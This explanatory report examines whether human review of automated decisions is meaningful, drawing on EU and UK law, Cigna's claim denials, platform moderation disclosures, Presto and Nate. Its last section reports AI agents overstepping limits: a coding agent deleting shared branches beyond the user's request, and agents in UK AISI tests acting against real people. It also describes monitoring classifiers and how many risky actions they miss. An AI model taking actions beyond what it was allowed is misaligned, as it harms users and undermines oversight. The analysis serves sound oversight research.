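In real review, the person is much more likely to reverse the model when it is wrong than when it is right. Changing outcomes is not enough, because a reviewer could change many of them by reversing every tenth decision without reading it.

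### Five conditions

Suppose an insurer's software refuses to pay for a blood test that a patient needed, and the refusal goes to a company doctor. She can reliably correct it only if five conditions hold:

1. **Authority**: she can approve the payment. If she can only add a comment, the refusal stands whatever she thinks.
2. **Competence**: she knows enough medicine to judge whether the patient needed the test, and enough about the software to know where it tends to go wrong.
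3. **Information beyond the model's score**: she can see the patient's symptoms and history. If her screen shows only the words "not necessary", her only evidence is the output she is supposed to check.
4. **Time**: she can read that history before the next case arrives. A record she has no time to open is no more use than a missing one.
5. **No penalty for disagreeing**: she loses nothing by reversing the software. A penalty can be as small as a form. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes five minutes of typing, a doctor with a daily quota pays for every disagreement.

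If a service fails any one of the five conditions, its review is probably nominal. Meeting all five makes a correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. The pathologists who repeated most of an AI's wrong diagnoses were qualified, had the cases in front of them and were free to disagree.

### Token review in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions, such as credit refusals, that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. EU regulators read it as a ban with three exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

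Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions but not those that also involve a person, so a company has a reason to hire somebody just to click "approve". To prevent this, the EU data regulators' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that a company whose staff rubber-stamp automatic profiles is still bound by Article 22.

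SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to the bank refusing a loan in almost all cases, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that it therefore made no difference whether people at the bank took part.

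Near-total agreement is weaker evidence than this suggests. A lender could read every application carefully and still refuse almost everyone with a low score, because few of them could repay. But the court had another reason for its ruling. Lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, so if only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, a rejected applicant could not have obtained a proper explanation from either company.

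Uber had blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and said that a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court also had no examples or figures showing what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

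The drivers had asked Uber for information about these decisions. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, but this did not establish that Uber was wrong about the fraud. WageIndicator reports that in a case decided the same day, drivers for Ola, another ride company, sought details including their "fraud probability score". The court treated those scores as automated decisions too.

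Uber lost on this point because it had too little evidence of what its reviewers did. A company with conscientious reviewers but no records could lose for the same reason.

### British guidance and the AI Act

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* puts this distinction into British law by defining a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act also makes such decisions easier to take. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, which took effect in February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

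The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data regulator, explained what "meaningful" review requires in its March draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the data behind the decision and have the authority to change it. The review must happen before the decision takes effect. A manager who checks clocking-in records before warning an employee about lateness meets the standard, but someone who only designed the system or entered the data does not. In November, the ICO's successor still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

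Under the draft, the reviewer must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. That is a sensible way to protect individuals, because a random audit does not help a person whose case fell outside the sample. But random audits may be the best way to discover that a model is faulty, so a service that wants both benefits has to review every decision and run audits as well.

When the ICO examined recruitment, it found human review that was only nominal. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates. Yet most employers said their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. In the ICO's case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

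The manager in that example gives one candidate a real review and another a nominal one in the same recruitment round. As in triage, a good candidate with a wrongly low score gets very little human attention. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the rejections are automated and provide the legal safeguards.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

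The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

These laws and guidelines all cover authority and competence, and most also cover information. None sets a minimum time per case, although time is often the easiest condition for an outsider to check. Fewer cover protection from penalties, but in 2019 the ICO wanted reviewers to be able to override a system without being penalised, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

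### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. The health insurer Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's medical directors signed the denial letter.

The refusal came from a system called PxDx, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses that justify the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. According to company records, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of over 300,000 denials in two months of 2022.

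At that rate, all 300,000 took about 100 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours on each of 41 working days, she would have had less than 10 seconds per claim. So the conclusion that she could not have read the files doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure.

Cigna calls the reporting misleading. In The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, the company gives this account:

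- PxDx is simple code matching, without AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures.
- It pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and its denials are less than 1% of all claims.
- Patients have already had the treatment, and most pay nothing extra after a denial.
- Medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims. A doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

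If the reporting is right, Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim and the competence to judge it, but lacked the time and information. They also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who stopped to read files would have looked slow, even if nobody objected to the approvals.

Cigna could argue that matching codes against a published list needs no judgement. The ICO's draft makes a similar allowance for simple rules. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the person who chose the rule has made the decision, and the machine only applies it. This defence is fair for a claim with a wrong code, but weaker for van Terheyden, whose symptoms had led his doctor to suspect a deficiency. An independent reviewer who read his medical record found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

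Patients sued Cigna, whose policies said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that the policies allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

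The court had to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so it has not decided what Cigna's doctors did. It also dismissed parts of the case for three of the six patients after Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their claims. By August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses. Under the timetable they proposed in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

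### A radiologist, a moderator and an adviser

When an AI found no lung clots in a scan, radiologists agreed with it 97% of the time. Radiologists who agree this often may well be doing real review. They are qualified, can see the scan and can write a different report. It is less clear whether they have enough time, or whether their hospitals discourage disagreement by asking them to justify only the reports that contradict the AI. The agreement rate doesn't help answer either question, because if the AI were right about 97% of these scans, a perfect radiologist would also agree with it 97% of the time.

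A moderator who may only pick a label can do real review only if one of the labels reverses the software's decision. Suppose software has removed a post, and the moderator can choose "hate speech", "threat" or "spam". None of these restores the post, so the review of the removal is nominal, even if the moderator reads carefully and picks the right label. Adding "no violation" would make real review possible, provided that choosing it restores the post. The labels might also help train a better model, but that would help other users later and leave this post hidden.

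An adviser who can phone the client but cannot change the portfolio has no authority over the algorithm's choice of funds. Correcting the client's retirement age on a call is real review of her answers, but not of the portfolio the algorithm builds from them. Under the ICO's draft, supplying data to a system that then decides alone does not count as meaningful involvement.

The adviser's work may still be more valuable to the client than a review of the funds would be. But calling it a check on the algorithm would be misleading, as would calling it nominal review if nobody had asked the adviser to check the algorithm.

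### What an override rate can show

The override rate is easy to measure and hard to interpret. Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that reviewers reverse, and *w* the share of correct answers that they wrongly reverse. The override rate is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

A service usually knows only the total. Very different combinations of *e*, *c* and *w* can produce the same one, as this invented example with 10,000 cases shows:

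| | Good model, attentive reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer | Good model, reviewer who reverses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mistakes reversed | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers reversed | 10 | 50 | 990 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Errors after review | 20 | 1,000 | 1,080 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, but one leaves 20 errors and the other leaves 1,000. The third reverses ten times as many decisions and increases the number of errors from 100 to 1,080, yet would look the most independent to an auditor who saw only the override rate.

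Regulators still have good reasons to collect override rates. ADGM, the authority that runs Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends recording how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output, and why, and flagging reviewers who routinely agree with it. The rate is most useful for comparing colleagues. If a service assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides 8% while another overrides 0.2%, they are applying different standards, and at least one of them is probably getting many cases wrong. Someone would have to reread a sample of their cases to find out which.

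To tell the reviewers in the table apart, a service needs cases where it knows the model was wrong. It can identify these from later events, such as a cancer diagnosis or a successful appeal to an outside body, or from the judgments of an independent panel. It can also plant mistakes itself. The first reviewer would reverse 90% of such mistakes, the second 5% and the third 10%.

A small test can show that human review is only nominal. Suppose a service plants 30 wrong decisions and the reviewer approves them all. Someone who normally caught one in ten would approve all 30 only about 4% of the time, so the reviewer is very probably catching fewer than that. The service should also plant some correct decisions, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. It must stop the planted wrong decisions before they reach a real patient or driver.

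Even a limited test like this would be much better evidence than a job description. If Uber had shown that its Kraków team cleared 24 of 30 drivers the software had wrongly accused, the Amsterdam court would have had figures to weigh.

### Whether a weak rule is worse than none

Green doubts that people can oversee government algorithms, and argues that rules requiring them to do so can cause harm. Such a rule may let an agency use an algorithm that is too unreliable to act alone, as long as an official makes the final decision. The official's presence then makes the algorithm seem acceptable. If it harms someone, blame can shift from the people who bought and built the system to the official who failed to catch the mistake.

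On this view, the rule leaves the public worse off than it would be after an honest argument about whether to use the algorithm at all. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to run something like the test with planted mistakes before an official signed any real decisions.

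The main reply is that a named human decision-maker is valuable even if she rarely catches a mistake. She is accountable for the decision, people who object know whom to challenge, and a court can ask her what she considered. If no one is named, a company can blame its software and the software's supplier can blame the company, which is close to the problem the Court of Justice faced in the SCHUFA case.

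The Cigna case partly supports this reply. The promise that a medical director would decide gave patients a legal claim about the process, as well as any dispute over whether they had needed a particular test. But van Terheyden did not get a careful decision, even though a doctor had signed his letter. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test was how he had found out about it. An outside reviewer finally overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

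Green is therefore right about nominal review, and the reply supports naming someone responsible for the system and offering a real appeal more than it supports requiring a signature on every decision. Meeting the five conditions also takes much less time if people review only appeals. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 300,000 denials would take 100,000 hours, while reviewing 15,000 appeals would take 5,000.

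British law now allows automated decisions and gives people the right to contest the result and have a person intervene. A company can offer this without claiming that anyone read the original case. It would still need to audit a sample of the decisions that nobody challenged.

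## Whether disclosed human involvement matches practice

A company can plant mistakes among real cases to test whether its reviewers catch them. Outsiders have to rely on the company's account, and the sixth premise of the argument for human review is that they can check that account.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A company's account of what people do can differ from practice in three main ways:

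- **Overstated review**: the company says that people are involved, but they are absent or only click "approve". European data law restricts decisions made solely by software, and many customers like to hear that a person is in charge, so a company gains by exaggerating.
- **Hidden work**: the company sells a service as automatic while people do much of the work. Investors pay more for software that can serve a million customers without a growing wage bill.
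- **Vague claims**: the company says something that no fact could clearly contradict, such as Meta's promise that people would keep a "key role". It can then cut staff without changing the text, and a vague sentence is hard to sue over.

A disclosure can also become false without anybody lying. Suppose a platform writes "our team reviews appeals" when it gets 1,000 appeals a week. Two years later, it gets 100,000 a week and software handles most of them, but the sentence stays on the website until somebody thinks to change it.

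### What platforms tell the EU about automation

When a platform removes or restricts a post in the EU, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a statement of reasons and to send that statement to a public database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more (*Automated Transparency*, 2024), so the database was the first chance to study individual decisions on this scale.

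Each statement has one field for whether software detected the post and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the EU's eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the statements with the platforms' own transparency reports, which cover slightly different periods.

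| Platform | Automated decisions in the database | Automated actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | None | 36.5% of actions on posts, 74.3% on accounts |
| Facebook | None fully automated | 94% of removals |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 98% of removals |
| TikTok | 95% of removals | 45% of removals |

X submitted about 466,000 statements and marked every one as free of automation. In its own report, which covers 54 days, X counted about 2 million actions, and its percentages imply that roughly 1.5 million of them were automated.

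X also dated every decision to the day the post went up. Trujillo and colleagues consider it very implausible that people found and acted on every post on its first day. The number of decisions alone doesn't rule out human review, because 26 moderators could handle the roughly 4,700 a day if each worked six hours and spent two minutes per decision.

X sent the database only decisions about illegal content, so its statements leave out most of what its software does to enforce X's own rules. That could explain why the totals differ, but not why every decision came on the first day. X also labelled 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, so careless form-filling is at least as likely as a plan to hide automation.

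Whether Meta's disclosure matches its practice depends on what "partially automated" means. Meta applied that label to nearly all its decisions, perhaps because its staff check how accurate the software is. Trujillo and colleagues argue that at least some of these decisions were fully automated, since nobody took part when the software removed the post. A user would probably agree. Checking a sample afterwards is useful, but it doesn't involve a person in the decision about a particular post.

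TikTok's figures differ in the other direction, with far more automation in the database than in its report. The report covered only September 2023 and the database started late that month, so they overlap by just a few days. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason not to assume that platforms always exaggerate the role of people.

### What changed after July 2025

In July 2025, the Commission introduced standard templates for transparency reports and adjusted the database to match. Trujillo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025.

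The templates made the contradictions easier to find but did not remove them. X submitted about 218,000 statements, again marking nearly all of them as involving no automation and dating them to the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram still classified no decision as fully automated, although Meta reported extensive automation elsewhere. Pinterest labelled most decisions "partially automated" in the database, but its own report showed very high levels of full automation. TikTok's database entries and its own report now roughly agreed on the automated share.

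The platforms' two sources often disagree even about how many decisions there were. These are the actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
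| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

Calculating the share of decisions made by people requires a reliable total, and the two sources for YouTube give totals that differ by a factor of about 180. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate, or detect actions that a platform left out of both.

The new templates require platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated tools in each of the EU's 24 official languages, which earlier reports lacked. These figures could be used to test the complaint by Meta's staff that its AI does worse outside English. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave them by neither language nor country.

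Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to clearly define solely, partially and non-automated moderation. That would help, but the database would still contain little about the person involved. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the format has 35 fields and identifies the platform, but not the role or body that made the decision. A moderator who thinks about a post for two minutes and one who approves fifty at a time could produce identical records.

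### Presto and the drive-through orders

Two American companies, Presto Automation and Nate, hid their use of people rather than their use of software. Presto took restaurant orders and Nate filled in checkout forms, so neither was an advisory service, and the people involved did the work rather than reviewing it. Both cases still show how a company can define a measure of automation to leave out human work.

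Presto sold a voice system called Presto Voice to drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the system "eliminat[es] human order taking". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, found otherwise. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked:

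1. The customer spoke, and software turned the words into text.
2. A worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software read the confirmation back to the customer.

People entered 100% of the orders in this version. In a more advanced version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, they entered about 70%.

Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate of over 95%, which was the share of orders in which restaurant staff did not step in. Investors could easily take it to mean the share that software handled alone. If staff stepped in on 5 of 100 orders and workers abroad typed all 100, the rate would still be 95%, although software completed none alone.

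In January 2023, one Presto executive worried that the company was promoting the system's accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its account in stages. In October 2023, after the SEC had begun to investigate, the company disclosed that workers outside the restaurants entered and corrected orders. In November it gave its first figure, saying that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. A month later it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants testing the advanced version, and that most of the others needed a person for every order.

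The SEC ended the case in January 2025 by ordering Presto to stop breaking the law. It imposed no fine, and took into account Presto's poor finances, its cooperation and its corrected filings. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had already sold its assets to an investor group in December 2024. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that the business kept its staff and customers under the new name.

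Hidden workers can make a service better for its customers. A Presto executive wrote in 2022 that accuracy could reach 95% or more "with humans". But anyone who uses that figure to judge the software alone will overestimate it. A restaurant chain that believed software alone was 95% accurate might buy a cheaper system without the workers and get many more wrong orders.

### Nate and the checkout forms

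Nate said its shopping app could complete purchases on any retail website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases, according to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

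They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the figures were a trade secret. In late 2021, Nate added simple bots to handle some purchases, although Saniger had repeatedly told people it did not use bots.

Nate raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC brought a civil case at the same time, seeking fines, repayment of gains and a ban on running public companies, according to its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). In December, MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and that the court had released him on a $250,000 bond. The claims against him remain allegations, unlike the findings that Presto agreed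 to settle.

If the allegations are true, both Nate's customers and its investors had reason to care. Someone who thinks software is filling in a form may be willing to give it their home address and card details, but less willing to let a stranger in a call centre see them.

### Advisers that may not use people

One American rule gives investment advisers a reason to hide human advice. Small advisers often have to register with each state where they do business. A firm that advises clients only through an interactive website can instead register once, with the SEC.

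The original rule let a web-only firm advise fewer than 15 clients a year by other means, including human advice, according to Stradley Ronon, an American law firm. The SEC removed that allowance in 2024. Software must now generate the advice from information that clients enter on the site. K&L Gates' *The SEC Limits the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024) explains that advice a person directs for a particular client doesn't qualify, even if it arrives electronically. If an employee phones a client and recommends more bonds, the firm falls outside the rule.

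SEC examiners had found that nearly half of the firms they checked were not entitled to register this way. Some had no interactive website, while others had staff who could expand on the website's advice (Federal Register, 2024). It is unclear how many were ineligible because their staff could give advice. The rule also covers a small part of the industry, and only 261 firms relied on it alone to register in June 2023. Large hybrid services such as Vanguard's don't need it, because a firm can also qualify for SEC registration by its size.

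European data law and this American rule give firms opposite incentives when they describe human involvement. A European lender that wants to avoid the restrictions on automated decisions has a reason to exaggerate what its staff do, while an American web-only adviser has a reason to play it down, even if its staff do the same work.

### False claims about AI, and missing policies

The SEC has also taken action against advisers that exaggerated their AI. In March 2024, two firms agreed to pay a combined $400,000 (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said it used its clients' data to train AI that could predict which companies would succeed, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Later that year, the SEC settled with another adviser over claims about AI-run trading (Seward & Kissel, 2024).

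In all three cases, the software did less than the firm claimed. None involved a firm that promised human review and didn't provide it. This may be because firms advertise human review less often, or because the claim is harder to disprove. An examiner can ask to see the AI, but a firm can usually produce an employee who sometimes looks at the AI's output.

A written policy is the obvious place to start checking, and many firms don't have one. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026) covered 411 American advisory firms in April and May:

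| | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have formally adopted AI tools | 80% |
| Have rules on acceptable use | 86% |
| Have a formal policy or procedure for human oversight of AI outputs | 48% |
| Have policies and procedures for testing AI outputs | 37% |

At least 32% of all firms, and at least two in five of those that have adopted AI, use it without an oversight policy. These minimums assume that every firm with a policy also uses AI.

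The figure may overstate the problem, because some firms probably use AI only to take notes or draft emails, and staff can check that work without a formal policy. It may also understate the problem, because the survey went to members and clients of the three organisations that ran it, and those firms may take compliance more seriously than most. The survey also did not test whether firms with a policy followed it.

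The SEC's priorities for 2026 include checking whether firms' statements about AI are accurate. Advisor Perspectives (2026) published an account of three firms, each with over $1 billion in assets, that could not give SEC examiners enough documents on how they governed AI, though three firms are too few to generalise from. In Financial Planning's *Monitoring employee AI use?*, an interviewee called Crawford expects examiners to request a firm's AI policy first and then proof that the firm follows it. The request for proof is the more useful of the two, and a firm could meet it with records of what its reviewers changed.

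### What triage software may do and what it does

American regulations allow radiology triage software to alert doctors to a scan that looks urgent, but not to remove scans from the queue or mark a spot on the original image. Radiologists are supposed to read every scan as they would have without the software.

The eight American sites that used AI to look for lung clots used it mainly as a second check rather than to reorder scans, because most radiologists had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived.

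The hospitals may not have broken any rule, since a radiologist still read every scan. But the change affects what evidence a hospital needs, because a test of how quickly software flags urgent scans doesn't show whether radiologists make better decisions after they see the flag. In the other American study of lung clots, the software did speed up reports during working hours, so it seems to have worked as triage there.

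Actual use can also be narrower than the authorised role. Vara's AI has a European certificate that covers reporting normal mammograms on its own, but Germany's screening rules don't allow this.

The evidence is limited. A couple of American studies of one condition can't show how hospitals in general use triage software, and they measured what radiologists did but did not measure what patients knew. There is even less evidence about what hospitals tell patients.

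People might not learn much even from a true statement about human involvement. "A radiologist reads every scan" was true in both the Swedish MASAI trial and the German PRAIM study, but a patient could not learn from it that most scans in MASAI's AI group had one reader instead of two, or that PRAIM's radiologists spent less time on scans the software had tagged as normal.

### A disclosure that outsiders could check

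Five numbers published together would be much harder to fake than a sentence about human involvement. This table gives invented figures for all five, for a platform that decides a million cases in a month, and compares each measure with what the Digital Services Act requires.

| Measure | Invented example | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases a person saw | 4%, or 40,000 cases | Partly: platforms must disclose automation when they restrict a post, but not when they leave one up |
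| Median review time | 45 seconds | No: only the median times to act on notices and to decide complaints, which include waiting |
| Override rate | 6% of the cases people saw | Partly: only the number of decisions reversed after complaints |
| Error rate on audited cases | 3% of a random 2,000 | Partly: indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools, but no standard random audit |
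| Backlog | 9,000 cases, up from 6,000 | No |

The numbers are most useful together. Reviewers changed 6% of 40,000 decisions, or 2,400. If the audit found errors in 3% of final decisions, about 30,000 mistakes remained among the million. Even if all 2,400 changes were right, people corrected only about 7% of the software's mistakes. The platform could truthfully say that its moderators fix thousands of errors a month, but readers would also know that about 30,000 remain.

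Outsiders could also look for contradictions in the platform's figures. The backlog grew by 3,000 and reviewers finished 40,000 cases, so about 43,000 must have joined the queue. If the platform reported that its software had sent people 60,000 cases, it would have to explain what happened to the other 17,000. Reviewer hours would provide another check. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) notes that the Act already makes large platforms report on the composition of their moderation teams. However, a headcount doesn't show how many hours people spent on reviews.

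The terms would need careful definition, as Presto's "non-intervention" rate shows. "A person" should include contractors and anyone else who handles the case, wherever they work. "Saw" should mean that the person opened the case before the decision took effect and could change it. Otherwise, approving fifty cases in a batch without opening them would count as fifty reviews. Someone outside the team under review should choose and judge the audited cases.

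The share of cases that people handled reveals very little about how the software works, though companies may object that it is commercially sensitive. They have a fair case for keeping a model's design secret, and platforms have good reason not to publish the exact thresholds that spammers would need to evade moderation. Small firms have a better objection, because a rate based on very few cases means almost nothing. An adviser with 200 clients, for example, might override the software twice a year. Such a firm could keep the records for its regulator instead of publishing them.

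Outside content moderation, the main rules on human involvement don't require companies to publish the five figures. EU data law requires companies to tell people about certain solely automated decisions, but not to report how long a reviewer spent or how often reviewers disagreed with the software. The SEC can punish an adviser for a false claim about AI, and its website rule limits who may give the advice, but neither of these requires a firm to publish any of the five figures. The US definition of triage software limits what the product may do, but doesn't require hospitals to report how their radiologists use it.

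## How far the lessons carry over to the oversight of AI systems

A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are versions of a codebase that people develop side by side. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from Anthropic's log of agents misbehaving.

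People have three chances to catch such a mistake. The user can refuse the command when the agent asks for permission. A monitoring model can flag the agent's transcript (the record of its messages, commands and results) for a person to read. An auditor can find the deletion later in a sample of finished work.

| Method | What software does | What the person does | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Plans the work and proposes each step | Allows or refuses the step | By task |
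| Reading flagged transcripts | Scores every transcript | Reads the suspicious ones | By case |
| Auditing samples | Finishes the work | Checks some of it afterwards | By stage |

The lessons carry over least well to audits. When a platform removes a post by mistake, the author can complain, and a person may then review the decision. Often nobody complains about an AI agent's mistake, so the auditor has to look for it.

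Timing matters more with agents than with scans, because an agent can do harm while it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced AI, says that a monitor's flag can trigger either human review or an automatic safeguard. In one of the institute's own security tests, agents took sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute then made, including monitoring tests as they run.

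### How often users say yes

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

We can't tell from the 93% figure, or from any override rate, how carefully users review requests. The 7% they refuse may include all of the dangerous ones or none.

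With experience, many users stop approving each action. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it for about 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a study by Anthropic. But the experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

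Trust is only one possible reason for the change. Anthropic notes in the study, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may be adjusting the default setting to suit their preferences as they learn what Claude can do. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session. The interruption rate, like the approval rate, doesn't show how many dangerous actions users miss.

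Anthropic has since offered a classifier that replaces the human approver. The agent can read files, and edit them within the project, without a check. For other actions, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

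The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 9 of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted (17%). With so few examples, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher for subtle mistakes, because all 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test left out actions that nobody noticed.

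Anthropic considers the classifier clearly better for people who had switched off permission requests, but arguably worse for people who read each one carefully. Anthropic gives no catch rate for the many users in between, who click "approve" without reading much.

### How much human review an agent needs

Most organisations that use agents still rely on people to judge the results. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in use or on trial. Of these systems, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Some teams sent low-confidence results to experts and checked a sample of the rest, which combines triage with an audit.

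These figures come from 2025, and agents now work through much longer tasks. Many participants also came from the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. "Human evaluation" also includes experts judging whether an agent's work is good enough, which is different from stopping a harmful action. But a more recent study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), also found that people who build AI products still rely heavily on human judgement, although they want automated evaluation.

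How much review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case would go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

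*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of cases the agent decides alone, *a* is its accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of the remaining cases that reviewers get right.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The researchers used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold, aiming for 81% to leave a margin, and the other half to check that the arrangement would reliably reach 76%. People had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. If the cases for review had been chosen at random, people would have had to review about 48% with either agent. Each agent's confidence therefore helped identify its mistakes, and Sonnet 5's was probably the better guide.

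It was still a weak guide. By the formula, roughly a quarter of the answers that no person reviewed would be wrong.

No people reviewed any cases in this comparison. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and the results depend heavily on that assumption:

| Reviewers assumed to be right | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 39.2% | 29.6% |
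| 80% of the time | 68.8% | 41.6% |

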